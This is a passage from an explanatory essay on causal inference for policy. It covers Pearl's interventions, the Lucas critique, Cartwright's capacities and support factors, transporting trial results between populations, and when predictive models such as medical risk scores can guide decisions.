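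That conclusion holds only if the policies work solely through smoking. A tobacco tax that paid for cancer screening could save lives even if smoking were harmless. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, allows for this by treating the ideal effect as a limit on what a policy can achieve through its effect on smoking. Anything the policy achieves beyond that limit must come from side effects.

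His third answer is that analysts can build the effects of complicated policies out of *atomic* interventions, which each set one variable. If an advertising ban affects cancer (Y) only through smoking (X), and nothing confounds smoking and cancer, then

P(y | do(ban)) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x | do(ban)) P(y | do(x)).

The formula also works with a confounder if smoking raises everyone's cancer risk by the same number of percentage points. Suppose it does so in the earlier invented population, where half the people smoke and a gene affects both smoking and cancer. The cancer rate there would be 24% if everyone smoked and 16% if no one did. If a ban cut the share of smokers to 40%, the rate would fall from its current 20% to 0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 16% = 19.2%.

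Suppose the ban also ends the advertisements that had persuaded some smokers to buy filtered cigarettes. If smoking then always left tar in the lungs, instead of 90% of the time, smoking would raise the risk of cancer from 16% to 25%. The cancer rate would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 16% = 19.6%, so half the benefit of the ban would disappear. An analyst who knew about the filters could get the right answer by changing the equations for both smoking and tar. Without that knowledge, she would predict 19.2% and couldn't detect the error from the calculation.

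Pearl suggests testing such models indirectly, by randomising something people can control and comparing the result with the model's prediction. For example, researchers could ban advertising in randomly chosen towns. This would reveal the mistake about filters, though with cancer it might take decades.

### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

A policy can also alter the relation it relies on. In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips reported that, in British records going back to 1861, wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists found a similar pattern for prices, and the *Phillips curve* seemed to show that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

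In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that past relations of this kind are a poor guide to new policies, because people adapt to what they expect a government to do (the *Lucas critique*). In their paper *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (also the title of a book by Cartwright), Cartwright and Efstathiou trace the worry back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the background causes in an economy change too erratically for past regularities to support predictions.

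An invented economy shows how this can happen. Employers and workers agree on wages a year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap relative to what firms can charge, and they hire more people. In percentages,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical country, inflation has varied unpredictably around 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. Unemployment has been 7% in years without inflation, 6% when inflation was 2%, and 5% when it was 4%. This relation is causal, so if the government surprised everyone with 4% inflation, unemployment would be 5%. But if the government announced that inflation would be 4% from now on, people would come to expect 4%, and unemployment would return to 6% even though inflation stayed at 4%.

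Adding expectations to the model solves this problem. Surgery on inflation alone represents the surprise, while the announced policy changes both inflation and expectations. The equation gives the right answer in each case, but economists can't learn it from the records. Expected inflation was 2% in every year, so an equation with a fixed 2 in place of expected inflation would fit the data just as well. To choose between the two equations, economists would need a theory of how people set wages, or evidence from a time or place where expectations had changed.

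Economists also couldn't be sure that expectations were the only thing missing from the model. After a few years of high inflation, unions might demand contracts that adjusted pay for inflation every month. Surprise inflation would then stop creating jobs, and the 0.5 in the equation would become 0. Economists could add the type of contract to the model, but only if they foresaw that it mattered.

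Cartwright and Efstathiou argue that a relation can survive changes in all the variables of a model and still fail when the structure that produced it changes. They call this the problem of *unstable enablers*. One of their examples comes from Mill, whose opponents thought it a law that women were poor leaders. Even if the pattern had lasted for centuries while other causes of leadership varied, it could still have depended on how society raised and educated women, in which case changing those practices would end it.

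Cartwright denies that adding variables always solves the problem, and she seems right about what economists can predict. They can usually describe a failure afterwards by adding a variable for whatever changed, but data from before the change may contain no trace of it.

### What does it mean to lower obesity?

Some policies are hard to evaluate because nobody has specified them. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) examined studies of how body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) affects the risk of death. Two people could reach the same index by different means, such as exercise or liposuction, and have different risks. Because the studies did not specify the means, Hernán and Taubman concluded that the studies violated consistency, the assumption that people who receive a treatment have the same outcome they would have had if assigned it.

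Pearl answers that consistency can't fail, because it follows from the definition of surgery and is a simple case of the axiom of composition given above. He defines do(obesity) as an imagined experiment in which nature alters the fat in a person's body directly, without changing diet or exercise. Analysts who want to know the effect of a diet can write do(diet) instead, or define a new operator that specifies how body fat is changed.

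He compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but the pressure still has a definite effect on how bumpy the ride is. Knowing such an effect can also be useful. A drug that only reduced obesity would not be worth buying if obesity affected nothing that people cared about.

Pearl concedes that body mass index is only a rough measure, and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors, but studies often record the index rather than the full list. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases* estimated how lower body mass would affect chronic disease in Belgium. The estimate assumes that every way of losing weight has the same effect, which the paper acknowledges "is unlikely to hold". It would therefore give a minister little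 help in judging whether exercise classes or surgery would prevent more disease.

Requiring a precise intervention creates difficulties. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, point out that an hour of exercise is vague in the same way as obesity, since it could mean running, cycling or boxing. Running is vague too, and the regress is endless. In other cases the means hardly matter. Different drugs lower blood pressure by different mechanisms, and patients generally benefit whichever one they take.

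Vandenbroucke and colleagues also object to limiting causes to things people can already change. Researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave doctors an effective way to lower it, and medical research often aims to find ways to control such causes. Tyler VanderWeele and others replied that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) asked in response what makes an intervention well defined. VanderWeele (2018) proposed that it is well defined if the value of the variable, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together determine the outcome or its probabilities. On this account, an intervention is ambiguous when someone describes it without specifying a part of that state that matters to the outcome.

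By this standard, vagueness is a matter of degree, and researchers can investigate how much it matters by comparing the effects of different ways of changing the same variable. If the effects are similar, as they seem to be for blood pressure, one estimate is enough for all of them. Otherwise, policymakers need a separate estimate for each.

### Hunting causes and using them

Cartwright and Efstathiou think the gap between evidence and policy reflects a problem in theories of causation generally. Some theories start from a method of finding causes, such as an ideal experiment. They explain why the method works, but not why its result will still hold when someone acts on it. Other theories start from the use of causes, and count a relation as causal only if people can rely on it when they act. These theories make causal knowledge useful by definition, but don't explain how to get it.

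The economists David Hendry and Robert Engle try to cover both by calling a relation causal only if it is also *superexogenous*, meaning that it will stay true under the policy change under consideration. The Phillips curve in the invented economy fails this requirement, but no one could have learned that from the old records. Cartwright and Efstathiou ask why anyone should bother with the usual causal tests if other evidence is needed to show that a relation will hold under the policy.

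This undervalues the usual tests. They can show that a barometer needle doesn't cause storms, so nobody has to investigate whether the relation between them would survive a policy of moving needles. The tests rule out many bad strategies, though they can't guarantee that the rest will work.

Cartwright's solution is to look for capacities, or stable powers. A magnet, for example, attracts a metal earring stuck between floorboards whether or not the earring moves. Someone who knows this can rely on the attraction in many settings, but can predict only that the magnet may well lift the earring, because dust and cobwebs also affect whether it moves. Cartwright and Efstathiou admit that this prediction is weak, so capacities don't close the gap between ideal interventions and real policies either.

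Cartwright argues in *Causation* that theorists have failed to find one account of causal laws because those laws have no interesting feature in common. This view is called *causal pluralism*. She thinks specific verbs carry information that the general word "cause" leaves out. Pearl diagrams an experiment in which farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms and grow more oats. The arrow would be the same whether the fumigant poisoned young worms or smothered their eggs, but a farmer deciding when to spray would want to know which it did.

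The example shows that someone has to supply the biology, which Pearl's framework could then represent with separate variables for eggs and young worms. Cartwright accepts that when a system satisfies Pearl's assumptions, his methods justify many conclusions about what would happen if someone acted on it.

### Pearl's open letter

In May 2010, Pearl published *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning "Causal Pluralism"* on his blog. He called himself "a devout mono-theist" about causation and wrote that he had seen every kind of cause defined and analysed with structural causal models. He asked Cartwright for one problem that these models could not express or solve, preferably with no more than ten variables. He wanted her to state the decision or question an agent faced, the agent's assumptions about the world, the data available, and what the agent wanted to find out.

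In the comments below the letter, a reader, Jonathan Livengood, suggested a counterexample. A department of about 25 students is electing a representative from two candidates, and someone wants to know how a third candidate would affect the result. Livengood thought adding a candidate was more like changing the possible values of the outcome than setting a variable. He also saw that a modeller could include the number of candidates as a variable from the start, which makes the counterexample weak.

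Two other objections are more plausibly mathematical. The chemical plant runs partly on chance, so it fits a structural causal model only if the model includes a hidden factor that determines each run's outcome in advance. Heckman objected that Pearl's scheme excludes loops such as the one between supply and demand, although Haavelmo's original example of changing an equation also involved a loop. People can settle disputes like these by extending the definitions and proving what follows.

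Most of Cartwright's examples would not meet Pearl's challenge, because a structural causal model can represent the nurses' form, the cigarette filters or the wage contracts once someone writes down how they work. But Pearl requires each problem to include the agent's assumptions, and Cartwright's main objection is that policymakers often don't know what to assume. Testing that objection would require giving an official the records and the proposed policy, and asking her to list everything the policy would change.

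## Carrying a causal result from one place to another

An official who can't foresee everything a policy will change can look for a place that has already tried it. If researchers there ran a trial of the policy itself, the effect they measured includes the policy's side effects, even those nobody thought of. But they measured the effect on the people in that trial, and the official wants to know the effect on the people she is responsible for.

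Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, compares a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu with a World Bank-funded project in Bangladesh that copied it. Both gave children extra food and taught mothers how to feed them well on very little money. The Indian project served the rural parts of the worst-nourished districts, where about 9 million people lived. Malnutrition fell, and the Bank's evaluators credited between half and three quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the area. In Bangladesh, Save the Children UK found that after six years malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as in areas without it. The teaching had partly worked, since carers in the project's areas generally knew more about looking after children.

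### Three meanings of "it works"

Cartwright says people confuse three claims. "It works somewhere" means that a policy produced its intended outcome in the group researchers studied. "It works in general" means that it does so widely. "It will work for us" means that it will produce the outcome in a particular place, given how people there will carry it out. She finds all three in one sentence by the economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, who wrote that credible evaluations of programmes can offer "reliable guidance" to governments and donors in other countries.

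A trial can establish only that a policy works where it was tested. For example, Kremer and Edward Miguel studied 75 primary schools in Busia, Kenya, and found that treating children for intestinal worms was a cheap way to improve attendance. Their study contributed to similar programmes in 26 countries. But Busia is near Lake Victoria and has some of Kenya's highest infection rates. Treating a child who has no worms is unlikely to improve her attendance.

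### What a trial measures

To show what a trial measures, Cartwright supposes that each participant's outcome follows the equation

Y = a + bX + W,

where X is the treatment, b is how much each unit of treatment adds for that person, W is the combined contribution of other causes, and a is a baseline. The values of a, b and W can differ from person to person. Suppose the experimenters set X to x in one group and to x′ in the other. The difference between the groups' mean outcomes is then

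T = [E(a | x) − E(a | x′)] + [E(b | x)x − E(b | x′)x′] + [E(W | x) − E(W | x′)].

In an ideal trial, random assignment makes X independent of a, b and W. Apart from luck, both groups therefore have the same mean baseline, the same mean b and the same mean contribution from other causes. The first and last brackets are zero, which leaves

T = E(b)(x − x′).

The trial measures the average of b multiplied by the change in X. If T isn't zero, the treatment must affect at least some participants. The derivation applies only to the participants, and other people may have different values of b or follow a different equation.

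The value of b can vary, although it is easy to treat it as a constant, as Cartwright admits she has done. A policy can rarely produce its effect without *support factors*, which are conditions a cause needs in order to contribute to its effect. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton give the example of a house that burns down because someone left the television on. This happens only if there is also something like a wiring fault and flammable material nearby. In the equation, b represents all the support factors together, and each combination gives b a particular value. The average effect therefore depends on how common each combination is among the people in the trial.

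Suppose a programme sends children home with books, and raises a child's reading score by 20 points if an adult in the household can read with her. Otherwise it does nothing. These figures are invented:

| | Households with an adult who can read | Households without | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study town | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 0 = 15 points |
| Target town | 10% | 90% | 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0 = 2 points |

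The trial's figure of 15 points is correct for the study town, but an official who expects the same result in the target town will be disappointed. A larger trial in the study town would have made her more confident in that figure, but it would still be wrong for the target town.

The usual advice is to look for trials in similar places. The US Department of Education, for instance, told schools to look for evidence from "school settings similar to yours". Cartwright considers this too vague, because two towns could have the same incomes, class sizes and teachers and still differ in the one respect that matters. She makes the same complaint about an experiment that helped families move out of high-rise public housing. Its researchers warned against applying the results to families whose homes or motives for moving were different, but she sees no system in their list of relevant features.

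She also thinks copying the mix of support factors in a study is wasteful. The official could send books only to the 10% of homes where someone can read, for a gain of 20 points for each child there. The official could also find volunteers to read with the other children, which might produce a larger average effect than the trial did.

### Why the Bangladesh project failed

Cartwright lists four requirements for using a result from one place as evidence about another. The two places must share the causal law involved, the target place must have the right support factors, people must describe the policy at the right level of abstraction, and an unbroken causal path must connect the policy to the outcome.

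Two places may not share a causal law, because such laws depend on the arrangements that give rise to them. Cartwright found three toasters on sale in Oxford, at prices from £41 to £158, and presumed that they had different mechanisms inside, although they were all designed to do the same job. Without evidence, she sees no reason to expect societies to be more alike than toasters. The new policy must also leave the law intact, and it may not if people change their behaviour in response, as in the Phillips curve example.

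According to Cartwright, the problem in Bangladesh was the level of abstraction. The planners seem to have assumed that teaching mothers about nutrition and supplying food for their children would improve the children's diet, as it had in Tamil Nadu. But families in Bangladesh often gave a child the project's food in place of her usual meal, which went to someone else. Mothers also had less control over food than the planners expected. Men did the shopping in rural areas, and in households where a mother lived with her mother-in-law, the older woman was in charge, which the evaluator Howard White called "the mother-in-law factor".

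Cartwright suggests that the two places may still have shared a more abstract law. Under this law, a child's diet improves when someone learns about nutrition, provided that person gives the child *extra* food, controls what the household buys and who eats it, and puts the child's interests first. Mothers in Tamil Nadu seem to have fit this description, but many in Bangladesh didn't.

This diagnosis came after the failure, and one failure can't show how much each proposed cause contributed. White wrote that only a sizeable minority of women lived with their mothers-in-law, so that factor alone can't explain why the project made no measurable difference. We could also treat control over food as a support factor and set b to zero for mothers who lack it, and the arithmetic would be the same. Cartwright's description is more useful in practice, because an official who checked only that the project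 had taught mothers and delivered food would have thought everything was in place. White learned about the mother-in-law factor by reading anthropology, so the planners might have found it the same way.

The right abstraction can also make a result more useful. In 1999, Oettinger studied how vendors at baseball stadiums responded when they expected larger crowds and therefore higher earnings. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke cite this as evidence about how workers respond to temporary pay rises. They are right only if a single quantity describes workers' responses in many settings and the vendors' behaviour is an instance of it. Cartwright says a study can measure such a quantity but can't establish that it exists.

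Her example of a broken causal path comes from British child welfare. Social workers may press a father to attend parenting classes so that he learns to care for his child better. But in some communities, being made to attend could humiliate him publicly, which might lead him to become violent towards the child. Good results among fathers who don't feel humiliated wouldn't reveal this danger.

Cartwright says that if any of the four requirements is missing, "you just can't get there from here". She is right about the inference from the trial, but the policy might still succeed in some other way.

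### Capacities

The size of an effect varies with the support factors, so Cartwright looks for something more stable to carry from one place to another. She proposes capacities, or stable powers, such as the magnet's power to attract an earring in the earlier example. In the equation above, bX is the treatment's contribution, and the outcome also depends on the other terms.

Cartwright and Stegenga (2011), in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, illustrate this with an industrial magnet. Centuries of study have established that industrial magnets can lift things, but nobody would hire one to remove a pile of rubbish without first checking what the pile contains. The magnet's owner may also cause it to fail while setting it up, for example by leaving its heavy packing case in the boot of the car she wants to lift.

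To predict what will happen, she needs a list of all the causes at work and a rule for combining them. If the magnet alone would accelerate an object upwards at 42 feet per second squared, and gravity alone would accelerate it downwards at 32, together they would accelerate it upwards at 10. Physics provides this rule. In social policy, people often assume that effects add up, and may have little evidence that they do.

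In the reading example, the capacity is the power of books to help a child who has someone to read them with. It is the same in both towns, although the average effect is 15 points in one and 2 in the other. The official can use her knowledge of the capacity to decide what to look for in her own town, but she can't work out the size of the effect there from that knowledge alone.

Repeated trials can support a claim about a capacity. Deaton and Cartwright describe a programme that gave very poor families livestock, training and other help. Researchers tested it in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and found largely positive and lasting effects everywhere except Honduras, where the chickens died. A trial in South India found no benefit, but the control group had access to similar help.

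These exceptions don't count heavily against the programme because they have good explanations. But someone could explain away any failure by naming a missing support factor afterwards. Cartwright raises a similar objection to the economist Gary Becker's theory that people maximise their utility, since an economist can fit it to any behaviour by choosing what counts as utility. A claim about a capacity is more informative if its defenders specify the support factors before the next trial.

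### Marking where populations differ

In 2011, Pearl and Elias Bareinboim published a formal theory of *transport*, the use of a causal result from one population to predict the effect in another. They start with a causal diagram for both populations and add a marker with an arrow into each variable that may arise differently in the two. Where they leave out a marker, they assume that the process producing that variable is the same in both. They then use the rules of do-calculus to determine whether the experimental results from the first population and the data from the target population are enough to calculate the effect in the target population.

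For the reading programme, the marker points to whether an adult in the household can read. Write z for this factor and use an asterisk for the target town. The formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

The trial gives P(y | do(x), z), the probability of each reading score under the intervention for children with and without a reading adult at home. A survey of the target town gives P\*(z), the share of each kind of household. Weighting the effects by these shares gives 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0 = 2 points, so the official can get the right answer without running her own trial.

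The formula works if holding z fixed blocks every path from the marker to the outcome once we delete the arrows into the treatment. The programme must also leave z unchanged. If z were the number of hours a child spends reading, the official would need to know how those hours would change under the programme, and she couldn't learn that from P\*(z).

The diagram matters because reweighting by the wrong variable can make a prediction worse. Suppose the researchers recorded only whether a household owned books before the programme began. In the study town, 80% of households with a reading adult owned books and no other households did, so 60% of all households owned them. The average effect was 20 points in homes with books and 7.5 in homes without. In a third town, 20% of households own books, and reweighting by book ownership predicts an effect of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 10 points.

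If the third town has few books because it has no bookshop, and as many adults can read as in the study town, the true effect is 15 points. Suppose instead that it has few books because few adults can read, and that those who can are as likely to own books as in the study town. Then 25% of households have a reading adult, and the effect is 5 points. The prediction of 10 is wrong in both cases. The marker would point to book ownership in the first case and to reading ability in the second, and the official can't place it correctly from the figures on book ownership alone.

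Bareinboim and Pearl also proved that their method is complete, so if it gives no formula for the effect in the target population, no other method can find one without further assumptions. In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pearl (2018) therefore calls the problem of generalising "solved".

The problem is solved for someone who already has the diagram. In Bangladesh, planners who hadn't thought about who controlled the food would have left that out of the diagram, and the formula would have given them a precise but wrong prediction. Even a correct diagram might not be enough. If every household in the study town had a reading adult, the trial would find an effect of 20 points but contain no information about children without one. The official might suspect that such children would benefit less, but she would not know P(y | do(x), z) for them, and they make up nine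 tenths of her town.

Deaton and Cartwright point out the same difficulty with circumstances that affect everyone in a trial. A trial during a period of low inflation can't show how a policy works when inflation is high, and a treatment that works in a cold climate may not work in the tropics. Reweighting also requires that the same causal equation hold in both places and that the recorded factors include every factor that alters the effect.

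### Are trials the gold standard?

Deaton and Cartwright argue against giving randomised trials a special status, though they don't oppose trials. They recommend choosing a method according to the question and what people already know.

Half of their argument concerns the accuracy of the trial itself. Chance imbalances can affect any single trial, and a few unusual participants can make the standard statistical tests unreliable. In one simulation, the true average effect was zero, but a few people benefited enormously. The standard test gave a false positive 14% of the time with 25 people in each group, and 6% of the time with 500 in each group. Large trials mostly avoid this problem, but many trials of social programmes are small.

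The other half concerns how results are used. Deaton and Cartwright criticise a comparison by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes around the world. J-PAL estimated that $100 bought 11.91 extra years of schooling through deworming in Kenya, but only 0.01 through cash payments to families in Mexico. A donor can conclude that deworming in Kenya bought more schooling per dollar than cash payments in Mexico. To conclude that deworming is better in general, she would have to assume that each result would hold in the other country too.

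They also mention trials in Kenya that tested the same intervention twice, once run by a charity and once by the government. The government's version had smaller effects. Who runs a programme can therefore be a support factor, and this often changes when a successful pilot becomes national policy.

The journal published several replies. *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met* (Cook, 2018) set out to organise and extend the criticisms of the "gold standard" label. In *Comments On*, Imbens was "more sanguine" about how economists were using experiments. Senn (2018) responded on a philosophy of statistics blog with *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*. He much preferred the part about generalising to the part about accuracy, which he thought repeated some invalid criticisms of randomisation.

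Several of the replies suggested ways to apply results elsewhere. Raudenbush (2018), in *On randomized experimentation in education*, recommended describing the people in a trial in enough detail for informed readers to judge whether similar groups would respond in the same way. Basu (2018), in *The trials of randomized control*, thought such judgements need intuition and are "inherently subjective". Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, asked Raudenbush in what ways the groups should be similar, which nobody can specify without causal knowledge. They told Basu that scientists routinely justify predictions about new cases by combining theory with many kinds of evidence.

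Raudenbush also argued that a result applies directly to a whole population if the trial's participants are a random sample of it. Deaton and Cartwright replied that a policy can work differently when everyone gets it. For example, a few cocoa farmers who receive fertiliser grow more and earn more, but if all of them receive it, the larger harvest can lower the price so much that they earn less than before. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the policy has changed the market.

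Etsuji Suzuki and Tyler VanderWeele proposed combining many trials to estimate the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. Andrew Gelman had defended a related approach in a debate with Bareinboim, published as *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012). Gelman would use results from other populations to improve the estimate for a new one, giving them less weight the more the effect varied between populations. Bareinboim wanted a demonstration that this approach could distinguish effects that can be transported from those that can't.

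Combining trials is useful when nobody knows the support factors, but the combined result may be too imprecise to act on. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how school attendance changes when families receive cash payments on conditions such as sending their children to school. Twenty-five were positive, but the estimates ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. An official could reasonably expect such payments to raise attendance, but would have little idea whether they were worth the cost.

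Deaton and Cartwright disagreed with Pearl about how much an official needs to know. They argued that transport theory requires "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure", which trials are meant to make unnecessary. Pearl replied that a trial deals with the unknown reasons why people choose a treatment, whereas transport requires knowledge of how two populations differ. Researchers may well have that knowledge, and they also have some control over whom they recruit.

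Pearl is right that the specification needn't be complete. In the reading example, the official can ignore hundreds of causes of reading scores, as long as each one either doesn't alter the programme's effect or is equally common in both towns. Pearl's point about recruitment helps a researcher who wants to apply a result to the population she recruited from. It helps less with applying a result from Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh, because no researcher controlled how the two places differed.

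In their answer, Deaton and Cartwright said they were "happy to recommend" Pearl and Bareinboim's work, with caveats. One was that its diagrams exclude loops, a restriction Heckman also objected to. They also took the theorems as formal support for their own view, because each theorem specifies what someone must know, besides the trial's result, to use that result elsewhere.

### Making a policy work in one place

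Sanders and Hirneis (2025), in *Turning research evidence into real-world impact is nobody's job*, note that many interventions that succeed in small trials, even cheap ones, fail when governments expand them. *What makes research adoptable at scale* (2026) adds that policymakers have few tools for judging whether a programme would suit their own circumstances.

Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, offer a method that starts from the place where the policy will be used. The person planning to use it writes down each step by which it should lead to its outcome. For each step, they list its support factors, anything that could stop or weaken it, and any safeguards. They also describe how the cause produces its effect and name the general tendency behind it, such as people's tendency to avoid things they think will hurt them. Like capacities, these tendencies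 describe what a cause contributes without guaranteeing the result.

One of their examples is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. Higher prices might reduce sales because people don't think the drinks are worth the extra money. They might also remind people of the government's health warnings, but this reduces sales only if people connect the higher price with the tax and care about their health. An official who is relying on the reminder should therefore publicise the reason for the tax. Manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they didn't need to raise prices as much. Cartwright and colleagues doubt that anyone could have guarded against this.

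They recommend collecting eight kinds of evidence about each step, including whether the support factors are present, whether another cause could explain the effect, and whether the effect has the expected size and timing. They judge the strength of the evidence in words, because officials rarely have grounds for exact probabilities. They also warn that the case for a policy is no stronger than the case for its weakest step. It can be much weaker, since five independent steps that each have a 90% chance of working have only a 59% chance of all working.

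The guide doesn't test whether officials who use this method make better predictions. The method would also be slow to apply to a policy with many steps, and an official could still overlook the one support factor that matters. Its advantage over a bare comparison with a trial is that it requires her to look for such factors at every step.

The authors revised the guide in September 2025 and February 2026 and renamed it *Can I make this policy work here?*, according to CHESS, the Durham University research centre that published it. A companion paper from February 2026 applies the approach to an HIV policy in South Africa. The new title fits the method better, because an official can often supply a missing support factor. In the town where only 10% of households have an adult who can read, the official could use the method to plan how to find readers for children who have none at home, then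 run a small trial to see whether their scores improve.

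## When a predictor can guide a decision

An official deciding whether to send children home with books needs to know what effect the books will have. A barometer is a good enough guide for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella won't affect the weather.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use a formula to separate decisions that need a forecast from decisions that need an effect. Let X<sub>0</sub> be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which can depend on both. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

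dπ/dX<sub>0</sub> = ∂π/∂X<sub>0</sub> (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X<sub>0</sub>.

The term ∂π/∂X<sub>0</sub> (Y) is the value of the action in itself when the outcome is Y, so calculating it requires predicting Y. The rest of the formula is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by the action's effect on the outcome, and that effect requires a causal estimate. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the prediction, because the umbrella has no effect on rain. A rain dance has value only if it brings rain, so deciding whether to hold one requires only an estimate of its effect.

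Suppose carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $1 and getting soaked is as bad as losing $5. Taking the umbrella is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The forecast can come from any association, as long as the forecast is accurate and the association continues to hold.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements, which about 500,000 people a year receive through Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good to someone who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Giving the highest-risk patients' operations to eligible people at ordinary risk would avoid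 an estimated 10,512 futile operations a year, but 38,533 patients who would have survived the year would have to wait.

Even this decision needs some causal assumptions. One is that the surgery doesn't affect who dies, so the researchers left out deaths in the first month, which complications might have caused. Another is that the patients most likely to die are not the ones a new joint would help most. They had no direct measure of benefit, but they found that physiotherapy, injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

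They also count bail as a prediction problem, because judges have to consider whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial. But jail changes that outcome, so the decision resembles the umbrella case only if the outcome is defined as what the defendant would do *if released*. The records show this only for people whom judges released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, therefore lists "constructing unbiased decision counterfactuals" among the things that make such predictions valuable.

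### Three predictors for one drug

A drug, like a rain dance, is meant to change the outcome. A predictor may still be a good guide to whether to give it, depending on what the hospital recorded and how doctors use the predictions.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented disease whose drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with hypertension. Suppose the hospital has enough records that any predictor it trains gives exactly the right survival rate for the information it uses.

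One predictor uses treatment and blood pressure. It predicts higher survival with the drug for patients with hypertension and lower survival for the others, so a doctor who chooses the option with the higher predicted survival will give the drug only to patients with hypertension.

The predictor described earlier, which uses only treatment, predicts 74% survival with the drug and 32% without it, so the same doctor will treat everyone.

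Many medical risk scores use a patient's characteristics but not the treatment she is about to get. A score based on blood pressure alone would predict 97% survival for patients with hypertension, most of whom get a drug that works for them, and 28% for patients without hypertension. If the hospital reserved the drug for patients with high risk scores, it would treat the people least likely to benefit.

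| Information used | Who gets the drug | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and blood pressure | Patients with hypertension | 47.1% |
| Treatment only | Everyone | 25.0% |
| Blood pressure only | Patients without hypertension | 17.9% |
| None (the doctors' existing practice) | 90% of patients with hypertension, 10% of others | 44.2% |

All three predictors would give correct survival rates on new records from the same hospital. The one that uses treatment and blood pressure can safely guide the decision because blood pressure blocks the only back-door path, as the official knows from the causal diagram. Adding a measurement taken the day after treatment might make this predictor more accurate but lead to worse decisions, because the measurement can hide part of the drug's effect.

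### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers considered testing a risk score with this problem on real patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an *AUC* of 0.86, meaning that it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method, had an AUC of 0.77.

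Another method in the project, which produced readable rules, found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than average. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to lower their death rate below the average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors also thought people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

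The researchers assumed that the neural networks had found the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't inspect a network to find other patterns like it. For instance, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, a network might have rated them as safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

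Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. They suggested that experts remove or redraw such parts of a model. This works only if the experts notice the problem, and they would probably miss a misleading pattern that looked medically sensible. Removing asthma from the model might also leave these patients' predicted risk too low, because the doctors believed that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital needs to know how likely a patient with asthma is to die *if sent home*, but the records contain few patients with asthma who were sent home.

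According to *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), much of the AI that medical services use to forecast illness still predicts its course under "observed care", meaning whatever treatment patients happened to get.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a predictor can change the data that people later use to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, with a news report that the price of oil will rise by $20 next week. People who see the report may rush to buy oil and push the price even higher.

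Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in a 2020 paper about repeatedly retraining and redeploying models. They studied when such a model's accuracy stabilizes or reaches its best possible level. But a model can predict the results of its own use very accurately even if those results are bad.

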